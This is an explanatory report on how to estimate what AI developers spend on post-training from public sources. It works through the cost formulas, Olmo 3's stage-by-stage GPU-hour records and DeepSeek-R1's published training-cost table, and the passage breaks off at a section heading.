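# Estimating what frontier AI developers spend on post-training from public sources

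## What a post-training budget includes

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Before post-training, a model can continue a passage plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or complete long tasks. Developers teach it to do these things with example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on tasks that a program scores.

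For most of the history of chatbots, post-training was a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, estimates that pre-training (the first, long stage of training on text) accounted for 90–99% of the computing used to train a model when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Post-training can no longer be assumed to take such a small share. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, reported in its announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that the model's post-training used more computing than the pre-training of its base model.

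The leading closed developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish their post-training costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. The first step is to decide what to count. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still differ by a factor of ten on its post-training budget if only one of them counts the experiments.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. This requires large clusters of chips running for weeks or months.

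Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, more selective dataset consisting of mathematics, code, text formatted as instructions, and long documents that extend how much the model can process at once. There is no agreed definition of where it begins and ends. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and offers its own definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it by size, as using less data than pre-training but more than the fine-tuning that follows. That rule doesn't always hold, since some fine-tuning runs are as large as mid-training runs. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs of 33 billion and 100 billion tokens, while *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens for the Allen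 Institute for AI's open model family of the same name.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now it learns to imitate example answers. Good examples are the scarce input, and people or a stronger model must write them.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Marking the answers accounts for most of the expense. *The state of post-training in 2025*, from the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that a human judgement costs roughly $5–20 and a judgement by another AI model costs less than one cent.

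Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. The model attempts a task, a scoring program or a second model grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Grading may involve checking a number against the known answer to a mathematics problem, or running code that the model wrote. RL requires tasks, graders and a very large amount of text that the model itself generates.

### Why reinforcement learning is expensive in its own way

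Pre-training and SFT use text that already exists, so the chips can process a whole passage in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In RL, the model must first write the attempts it learns from, called rollouts, one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can write, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

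Rollouts also differ in length. A hard problem takes many more tokens than an easy one, and in a simple set-up, chips that finish early sit idle until the slowest rollout in the batch is done. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts rollouts at 75–80% of post-training time. *SortedRL* puts them at 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. *TAILROLL* (2026) timed RL on a 14-billion-parameter model with the same cap and found that rollouts took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in each training step, or 62%. Halving the cap cut the whole step to 976 seconds, less than a third of the time.

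All three works propose ways to speed up rollouts, which gave the researchers a reason to measure where rollouts are slow. The same pattern appears in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which set out to measure Olmo 3's energy use, not to speed up rollouts. It found that rollout generation took 87% of the post-training energy specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model.

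The cost of RL is hard to estimate because it depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task, and the length of the attempts, which announcements rarely include. Cursor disclosed that it scaled RL for Composer 1.5 twentyfold over the previous version, but it didn't publish the earlier amount, so the new total can't be calculated.

### Units and the conversion to dollars

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. It is the easiest unit to price because cloud companies rent chips by the hour, but GPU-hours on different chips are not equivalent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their chips, with all usage converted into a common unit such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and that they publish the conversion ratios.

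A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and researchers usually state the size of a training run in total FLOP. No real workload reaches a chip's peak rate in FLOP per second, and the share of the peak it does reach is called utilisation. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, got 41–43% in pre-training.

With these and a price per GPU-hour, an estimator can turn arithmetic into money:

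cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a hypothetical training run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 9 × 10¹⁷ over the 3,600 seconds in an hour. The run therefore needs about 1.11 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

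*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, applies the formula to two Chinese developers with inputs close to these. It uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's H800 chip and a price of $1.50–3.00 per hour. The peak depends on the number format, so the analysis raises it to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for a model trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which cuts the estimated cost by a third if nothing else changes.

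Utilisation is the largest source of error. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training and SFT, but for RL they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The invented run would cost $2.8 million at 20% utilisation and $56 million at 1%, for the same number of FLOP. A dollar figure for RL that starts from FLOP is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Where a developer has published GPU-hours, an estimator should use those and skip the first half of the formula.

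### The parts of the budget

The formula estimates the cost of computing, and it is easiest to apply to the final run, meaning the run or chain of runs that produced the released model. The budget also includes development compute, which is the compute used for everything the developer tried first. Post-training takes a lot of experimentation. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because the theory, especially for RL, is too weak to predict which settings will work. Testing each candidate also takes compute, and a reasoning model writes long answers to test questions just as it does in training.

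Developers also use compute to generate and filter synthetic data, meaning examples and judgements produced by other models. They may train a reward model, a separate model used only to score answers during RL. This compute is easy to miss because it falls outside the training run itself, but it can be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case.

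A post-training budget also includes costs that can't be found by counting chips. Developers pay people to write example answers, compare outputs, devise tasks and draw up scoring rules. They also build or buy training environments, each of which consists of a task, a simulated setting (such as a code repository or a mock office) and a program that scores the result. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Developers also pay the researchers and engineers who run post-training.

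Spending on people and spending on computing can substitute for each other. A developer that uses a model to judge answers replaces a data supplier's bill with a smaller computing bill. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot used models to generate entire environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules. The cost of an environment appears under salaries if the company's own engineers build it, and as a purchase if an outside firm does. An estimator who adds a headcount figure to a figure for environments should therefore check that no one is counted in both.

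### Where to draw the lines

Post-training here means all training after pre-training, mid-training and long-context extension. Not everyone uses this definition. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open base model from Moonshot. That 85% may include some mid-training. Before its RL, the previous version, Composer 2, went through continued pre-training on the same base, which most definitions count as mid-training. If Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe, its post-training share is below 85% by an amount that Cursor has not disclosed.

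Sources also disagree about which costs count as post-training. Morrison and colleagues count one SFT stage as part of the base, because both the reasoning and the instruction-following variants of Olmo 3 build on it, so their post-training totals start after that stage. Dean and Larsen file RL rollouts under internal inference, with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. In a disclosure that follows their format, the line for research and development would therefore leave out the largest part of the cost of RL.

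When several models share a base model, post-training's share of the cost depends on how the base is counted. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If a base costs 100 and two variants cost 20 each to post-train, post-training is 17% of each variant's cost when the base is counted in full for both, and 29% of the combined cost when the base is counted once. Denain and Wu count a base only once, which is the sounder rule for a company's total. Either method is acceptable for the cost of a single model, but the two should never be mixed in the same comparison.

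Including experiments changes the figure more than any of this. Morrison and colleagues found that development took over 91% of the computing at every post-training stage they measured in the Olmo 3 project, so a budget that includes experiments is more than ten times as large as one that covers only final runs. The ratio could be different at a frontier developer, because Olmo 3 is a research project with comparatively small models. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern in company accounts, where final runs of all kinds made up only 10–23% of spending on R&D compute at three developers.

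The last choice is whether to estimate spending for a model, a year or a company. A figure for one model suits questions about what that model cost to develop, but it leaves out research that served several models and models that were never released. A company's annual figure includes both but can't be matched to a particular release, because the spending comes before the launch. Denain and Wu account for this lag by pairing each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, which is reasonable but only a guess.

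### Why people want the figure

Some people want to know what developers spend on post-training so they can see where AI progress comes from. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits tied partly to pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this measure misses what RL adds. According to 凤凰网科技, he gave the example of GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to do more RL. Outsiders could see that shift only if they had some idea of what companies spend on each stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*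 proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing. That would help, though a breakdown by training stage would help more.

Lawmakers have a related problem, because several rules single out models whose training compute exceeds a threshold but count that compute differently. Epoch AI points out that the EU's AI Act includes the compute used for synthetic data, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, left it out. Compute for reward models isn't counted at all. Thresholds can also be too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家, another Chinese outlet. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

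Others ask whether it is getting more expensive to make models behave as their developers intend. Most of that work happens in post-training, but the cost of post-training gives at most an upper limit. As Kaplan describes it, a model learns to be helpful, honest and harmless in the same RL stage in which it learns to solve science problems and write code.

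## A fully measured case: Olmo 3

The most complete public record of post-training costs covers Olmo 3, a family of models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2025. The models come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. In May 2026, Morrison and colleagues, two of whom had helped build the models, published the GPU-hours for every stage of training, counting experiments and failed runs separately.

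### Measuring hours and power

Ai2 trained the models on a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips in Texas, with eight chips to a server. Morrison and colleagues counted the GPU-hours each stage used and measured the power draw of individual chips at intervals of less than a second. To estimate the whole data centre's power draw, they multiplied the chips' draw by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads.

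For a cost estimate, the hours matter more than the energy, because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The power readings are still useful because they show how much the chips sat idle. Chips drew 620–649 watts in pre-training, but only 130–220 watts when updating the model during RL.

Morrison and colleagues estimate that the chips generating rollouts draw about 600 watts each, and their energy figures for all four models' rollouts match that flat rate multiplied by the GPU-hours. The generator's 87% share of the larger Think model's later post-training energy therefore depends on that estimate. Its 71% share of the GPU-hours for the same work is the better number for a budget.

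### The 32B Think model, stage by stage

The table covers the final runs for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The prices are based on the rate of $2 per H100-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume in Ai2's technical report.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Data-centre energy (MWh) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | 1,423 | $2,101,000 |
| Mid-training and long-context extension | 52,555 | 67 | $105,000 |
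| Thinking SFT, first run | 9,015 | 12 | $18,000 |
| Thinking SFT, second run | 9,055 | 12 | $18,000 |
| DPO | 661 | 0.5 | $1,300 |
| RL trainer | 27,400 | 12 | $55,000 |
| RL generator | 68,500 | 86 | $137,000 |
| **Total** | **1,217,473** | **1,613** | **$2,435,000** |

There are two SFT runs because Ai2 trained two copies of the model at different learning rates and merged their weights. With both runs included, post-training took 114,631 GPU-hours, or 9.4% of the total, and cost about $229,000. RL accounts for 84% of that.

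After the SFT stage that both versions share, Instruct took 7,128 GPU-hours and Think took 96,561, about 14 times as many. (The paper's headline ratio of 17 refers to energy.) Most of the difference in GPU-hours comes from the length of the answers and the number of training steps. The RL trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct.

### Why generation dominates

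Ai2 split its RL chips into two groups. The generator, with 160 chips, produced the rollouts. The trainer, with 64 chips, used the scored rollouts to update the model and sent the new weights back to the generator. In each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 prompts, for 1,024 rollouts. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

In one run that Ettinger and colleagues call broadly representative, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125. Generation and training ran at the same time, so each step lasted as long as generation did, and the trainer was idle for most of it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the trainer was idle about 75% of the time across the project.

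Ai2 couldn't simply take chips away from the trainer, because updating a model takes much more memory than running it. In Ai2's set-up, 64 chips was about the smallest group that could hold the 32B model, though the team suspects a better arrangement exists. Morrison and colleagues note that adding chips to the generator helps only up to a point, because the longest rollouts still delay the rest.

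Software made a large difference to how much compute RL used. Ai2 started filling each free slot with a new rollout as soon as an old one finished, which avoided wasting up to 54% of the generator's capacity, and updating the generator's weights without pausing generation. In a two-hour benchmark on older A100 chips, these and other changes raised output from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. An early RL run on the 7B model took 14 days on nine servers to go through the data once, or about 24,200 GPU-hours. The improved system did the same in seven days on five servers, or about 6,700 GPU-hours. An outsider who knew the number of tasks, the attempts per task and their length, but not how efficient the software was, could still misestimate the GPU-hours by a factor of three or four.

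These figures also provide a check on the formula that converts FLOP into GPU-hours. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. For 32 billion parameters and 18.7 billion tokens, that comes to 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 95,900 GPU-hours of RL could have delivered 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the chips' peak rate, so utilisation was about 1.4%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out discarded rollouts and the extra arithmetic for long texts. It is still near the bottom of the 1–10% range in Denain and Wu's appendix and well below the 5–20% in their main text. Assuming 10% would have put the cost of this RL run at about a seventh of the real one.

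Other developers face the same bottleneck, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the same two software remedies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger RL system that can use up to 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, compared with Ai2's 2.5 to 1.

RL doesn't always account for most post-training compute, however. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,205 GPU-hours for SFT and 763 for RL. The paper's released model came from step 40 of its RL run, whereas Ai2 lists 750 steps for the 32B Think model. An estimator needs evidence that the RL run was long before assuming that RL was the main expense.

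### What changes when experiments count

The hours above cover only final runs. Morrison and colleagues also counted the hours spent on experiments, but only as a combined figure for both sizes and both versions. The last column below divides total hours by final-run hours.

| Stage | Final runs | All hours | Multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training, long context and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 40 |
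| SFT | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 35 |
| RL trainer | 35,605 | 503,049 | 14 |
| RL generator | 79,537 | 909,581 | 11 |
| **Total** | **1,485,329** | **8,335,040** | **5.6** |

SFT, DPO and RL took 138,382 hours in the final runs, or 9.3% of the final-run total. With development included, they took 1,779,534 hours, or 21.4% of all hours. Post-training's share more than doubles because including development multiplies its hours by about 13, but multiplies pre-training hours by only 3.2. At $2 an hour, the cost of post-training rises from about $277,000 to about $3.6 million.

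For the SFT stage of the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 36,900 GPU-hours in total. The two SFT runs in the table of final runs add up to 18,070 GPU-hours, about half of that. The other two candidates count as development because they contributed nothing to the released weights.

Mid-training has the highest multiplier, so post-training's share depends heavily on how mid-training is classified. If mid-training, long-context extension and data mixing counted as post-training, the share would be 13.5% of the final runs and 51% of all hours. The 51% is probably too high even on that definition, because some of the data-mixing experiments may have served pre-training.

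Both shares exclude the hours spent on synthetic data. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to produce data for SFT and DPO and to filter out RL prompts that were too easy. Each of Frontier's AMD MI250X chips contains two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count separately at 200 watts each. They warn that these hours aren't comparable with H100 hours. They estimate that the work caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs combined (675 tonnes against 647). If we convert the hours by power, which is a crude method, three of them equal one H100-hour, and post-training's share of the whole project rises from 21% to about 34%. The true conversion rate could be quite different, but leaving these hours out altogether clearly overstates pre-training's share.

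GPU-hours don't include some other costs. Ettinger and colleagues used Amazon's cloud service to run the code the model wrote during RL, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite problems and write test cases.

Failed runs account for a minority of development compute. The Olmo 3 figures don't separate failures from other experiments, but *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) separates them for Moshi, a speech model. Failed runs and ablations (experiments that change or remove one component to see its effect) each took about a tenth of Moshi's development compute. Of 1,472 failed runs, only four used more than a GPU-year. Better engineering would prevent some failures, but most of the development cost would remain.

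### Ai2's own price for the same model

Ettinger and colleagues price the 32B Think model at $2.75 million, compared with $2.43 million for the final runs in the first table. They counted 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips reserved for Olmo 3. This comes to 1,376,256 GPU-hours at $2 each.

The calendar method counts the cost of the whole cluster for the full 56 days, including restarts after crashes, tests between stages, runs at rejected learning rates, and idle chips. It leaves out the earlier research, because Ai2 had worked out its recipe on models of 7B or smaller before that period began.

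For the base model, the two methods nearly agree. The calendar gives 47 days, or 1.16 million GPU-hours, and the stage-by-stage count gives 1.10 million. For post-training, the calendar gives nine days, or 221,000 GPU-hours, almost twice the stage-by-stage count of 114,631. Pre-training used the full cluster for most of its run, whereas RL used only 224 of the 1,024 chips. Multiplying elapsed days by cluster size is therefore reasonable for estimating the cost of pre-training but not of post-training.

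The sources also disagree about the length of the RL run. Ettinger and colleagues say the final RL runs for the 32B Think model took about five days, which is roughly 27,000 GPU-hours on 224 chips. Morrison and colleagues count 95,900 GPU-hours, which would take almost 18 days on the same number of chips, but the calendar allows only nine days for all of post-training. Neither source explains the difference.

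The number of tokens suggests that the larger count covers more than the run Ai2 describes. At 1,024 rollouts a step, 750 steps produce 768,000 rollouts. Those rollouts would have to average about 24,000 tokens each to reach 18.7 billion, but Ettinger and colleagues report a mean of 14,628. The larger count may include restarted segments or part of a later extension. So even in the best-documented case, the final RL run is uncertain by a factor of 3.6.

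After the November release, Ai2 resumed its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. This extension added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000, which is more than either figure for the original run. Ettinger and colleagues report gains of more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and more than 5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. In total, RL for the 32B Think model took between 140,000 and 209,000 GPU-hours, or 13–20% of the hours spent on pre-training, depending on which figure for the original run is right and whether it already includes part of the extension.

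The $2.75 million figure leaves out those 21 days, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives it as the cost of Olmo 3.1 without that qualification. Anyone taking a training cost from a comparison table should check which version of the model it covers.

### What carries over to frontier developers

A figure for final runs leaves out most of the spending, and this is the lesson from Olmo 3 that transfers best to other developers. In an earlier study of models that had mainly gone through pre-training, Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half of the compute. For Olmo 3 it took 82%, and they attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Frontier developers have at least as many stages, and Epoch AI's study of company accounts points to a similar overall proportion.

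The post-training multiplier of 13 applies much less well to other developers, because it depends on the length of the final run. If we add the Olmo 3.1 extension to the final runs, assuming no further experiments and no overlap, the multiplier drops from 13 to about 7.5. Post-training's share of the final runs rises from 9% to 16%, but its share of all hours rises only from 21% to 22%. A frontier developer that runs RL for much longer could therefore have a far lower multiplier than Ai2 while spending far more on experiments.

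A frontier developer may also run more experiments. Ettinger and colleagues write that RL experiments were too slow and expensive for them to test every choice they wanted to. They reused the 7B model's mix of RL tasks for the 32B model because they lacked the time and compute to develop a new one. Ai2 is well funded for a research institute, with an award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). But all the H100 time in the Olmo 3 project, including experiments, would cost only about $17 million at $2 an hour. A company with a much larger budget can try many more ideas at once, and on larger models. Olmo 3 doesn't show how these two effects balance.

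Model size also limits the comparison. A frontier model may have many times Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters, although its cost per token depends on how many it uses at a time. Its RL tasks are probably longer too. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think on mathematics, short programs, instructions and chat, which a model can answer in a single response. Morrison and colleagues expect that tasks with many actions and tool calls could increase the tokens per rollout by orders of magnitude. The number of rollouts can also be larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports more than 80 million across twelve production jobs, about a hundred times the 768,000 in Ai2's 750 steps.

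Ai2 also saved money by building on other organisations' work. For DPO, it took the better answers from Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Most of its RL prompts came from existing public datasets, and Qwen3 32B also graded the chat answers. A frontier developer can use its own earlier models in the same way, but for abilities that no existing model has, it needs new tasks and either experts or programs to score the answers. Ai2 paid for very little new human data, so Olmo 3 is no guide to what those tasks and experts cost.

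## DeepSeek-R1: checking a stated training cost

Few developers publish a stage-by-stage record like Ai2's. Most open-weight developers that discuss cost give a single total and a sentence or two about the hardware. An estimator can still check such a total, and DeepSeek-R1 is a good model to practise on because its developer has published both a cost and most of the settings behind it.

R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The first version of its paper gave no training cost. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a cost table in its supplementary information. DeepSeek had added technical details in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

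### Adding up the published table

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature, splits the cost into three parts and uses an assumed rental price of $2 per H800-hour.

| | R1-Zero | Creating SFT data | R1 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H800 GPU-hours | 101,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost | $202,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 | $294,000 |

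DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, starting from the base version of its V3 model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed languages and its answers were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples derived from R1-Zero's answers, and ran RL again. The resulting model generated most of the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek then used to fine-tune the V3 base, before finishing with a second RL stage.

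The text beside the table gives the hardware: 512 chips for about 198 hours for R1-Zero, and the same 512 chips for about 80 hours for R1. The sum is therefore:

512 × 198 + 5,000 + 512 × 80 = 101,376 + 5,000 + 40,960 = 147,336 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that is $294,672, which matches the table after rounding. The only discrepancy is in the length of the R1 phase, which DeepSeek describes as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", although four full days are 96 hours. The table evidently uses 80 hours, and using 96 would add about $16,000.

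This sum reveals two mistakes in press accounts. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave the $294,000 figure and said R1 trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. Those hours cost only about $82,000, or 28% of the stated cost. The report left out the R1-Zero run, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost.

The other mistake is the claim that DeepSeek used 648 GPUs. It probably comes from dropping the asterisk in "64*8", the number of GPUs given in the supplementary information. With 648 GPUs, the same running times would give about 185,000 GPU-hours and $370,000, which don't match the table.

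Reuters also reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. But DeepSeek's figure covers only the training done after the foundation model was complete.

### What the $294,000 leaves out

The largest omission is the base model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 H800-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. These total 2,788,000 hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. With V3 included, R1 took about 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 is 5% of that cost.

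V3's reported GPU-hour total is plausible. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and 14.8 trillion tokens, which multiply to exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI calculated from the model's size that pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak 8-bit rate, an ordinary utilisation for a model of this type. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure, but priced them at only $2.9 million because it assumed a much lower hourly price. Estimators comparing developers should therefore compare GPU-hours first, then apply the same hourly price to all of them.

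V3's table lists 5,000 hours for post-training, or 0.2% of the total. This figure is correct but misleading, because DeepSeek gave V3 its reasoning ability by training it on the output of R1-series models, and the table leaves out the cost of training those models. At least one R1-series model must therefore have existed before V3 came out in December 2024. Neither table shows whether that model's hours are among the 147,000.

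The R1 table also leaves out experiments and other training runs. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and doesn't say how many hours that took. It also ran the R1-Zero recipe on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's data. The table also omits the two reward models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety, though training them was probably cheap. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers in a single pass, and the safety model on 106,000 labelled examples.

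Human annotators also rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then produced more rewrites in that style, and people checked them. DeepSeek gives no cost for this human work or for its researchers.

Finally, $2 an hour is a hypothetical rent, which is one reason to treat the dollar figure with care. DeepSeek refers to the H800s that trained V3 as its own cluster, and the cost of an owned chip depends on its purchase price, its useful life and how much of the time it is in use. Ettinger and colleagues cite V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual practice of reducing a training project to a single dollar figure. They reported elapsed time for Olmo 3 because they considered it more representative.

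DeepSeek doesn't say whether R1's 41,000 GPU-hours include fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, but omitting it would make little difference. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so two to three passes over them total 8.6–12.9 billion tokens. At V3's pre-training speed, that would take 1,600–2,300 GPU-hours, or less than $5,000.

### Estimating RL compute from a recipe

Developers often describe how they trained a model without saying how long it took. An estimator can then build up the arithmetic from the recipe:

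RL FLOP ≈ updates × rollouts per update × tokens per rollout × active parameters × 8

An update is one adjustment of the model's weights. The 8 is the sum of 2 operations for generating a token and 6 for training on it, as in the Olmo 3 calculation. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters are active.

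*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same formula but adds 2 operations if training involves a reference model. This is a frozen earlier copy of the model that also processes every rollout, so that training can penalise the model for drifting too far from this copy. R1-Zero's training used a reference model, so its multiplier should be 10.

The updated preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supplies nearly all the inputs for R1-Zero. Each update used 512 rollouts (16 answers to each of 32 questions), so the run's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million rollouts.

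DeepSeek also writes that each round of generation produced 8,192 answers. It split these into 16 batches of 512 and made one update from each. A figure caption confirms that a training step means a single update. Multiplying 8,192 by the 10,400 steps would therefore give 85 million rollouts, which is 16 times too many.

The size of the dataset also supports 32 questions per update rather than 512. DeepSeek says the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions at 32 per update and 3.3 million at 512. The supplementary information lists about 80,000 reasoning questions, which rules out 3.3 million but leaves the difference from 208,000 unexplained.

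The one missing input is the average answer length, which DeepSeek shows only in a graph. Epoch AI read about 4,000 tokens from the graph in the January version, which covered roughly the first 8,000 updates. After update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the answers became much longer. If they averaged 13,500 tokens from then on, the average for the whole run would be about 6,000. An overall average of 8,000 would require the late answers to average almost 23,000.

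The disclosed 101,376 GPU-hours could have delivered 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the H800's 16-bit peak. Dividing the FLOP used in training by this maximum gives the implied utilisation.

| Assumed mean length (tokens) | FLOP, multiplier of 8 | Utilisation, multiplier of 8 | Utilisation, multiplier of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6,000 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 8,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.5% | 4.4% |

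The best single guess for utilisation is about 3%. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier text. Epoch AI estimates that, for V3's design, attention roughly doubles the arithmetic of generation at these lengths. Including it would raise the 3.3% to 3.9%. Measuring against the chip's higher 8-bit peak would cut every figure in the table by about a third. Neither correction changes the estimate much, but the mistaken count of 85 million rollouts would imply a utilisation of 52%. That is far above even V3's pre-training utilisation, so an estimator who gets it should check the recipe for the error.

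R1-Zero's disclosed 101,000 GPU-hours help to choose between the two ranges that Denain and Wu give for utilisation in RL. With a mean length of 6,000 tokens and a multiplier of 10, the 5–20% in their main text gives 17,000–66,000 GPU-hours, which is too low, while the 1–10% in their appendix gives 33,000–332,000. A utilisation of 3.2%, the logarithmic midpoint of the appendix range, gives 105,000. Such a close match is partly luck, since the answer length is a guess, but Olmo 3's 1.4% also falls in the lower range. For a long RL run on reasoning tasks, 1–10% is the better assumption, with a central value near 3%.

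### Why so much of the chips' capacity went unused

DeepSeek's 10,400 updates came from 650 rounds of generation over 198 hours, so each round took about 18 minutes. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer takes 11 minutes to reach the original length limit and 22 minutes to reach the later one. If at least one of the 8,192 answers in every round reached the limit, waiting for the longest answers would account for about 143 of the 198 hours. The real wait was probably shorter, because DeepSeek used a technique that drafts several tokens at once, partly to speed up the longest answers.

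DeepSeek also used the same chips to generate a round of answers, then run the reference model, and then train on the results. After each phase, the system moved the models it had just used out of the chips' memory to make room for the next ones. Ai2 instead kept separate groups of chips for generation and training, and lost time when the training chips sat idle.

DeepSeek's description of R1's first RL stage doesn't include the number of updates, but R1-Zero's rate of about 9.7 GPU-hours per update allows a rough estimate. At that rate, the 1,700 updates in R1's second RL stage would have taken about 16,600 GPU-hours. Subtracting those hours and the hours for fine-tuning from R1's total of 41,000 leaves about 22,000 for the first stage, or roughly 2,300 updates. R1's answers may have been longer or shorter than R1-Zero's, which would change the estimate, but R1 probably needed far fewer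 updates than R1-Zero.

### An outside estimate and how it fared

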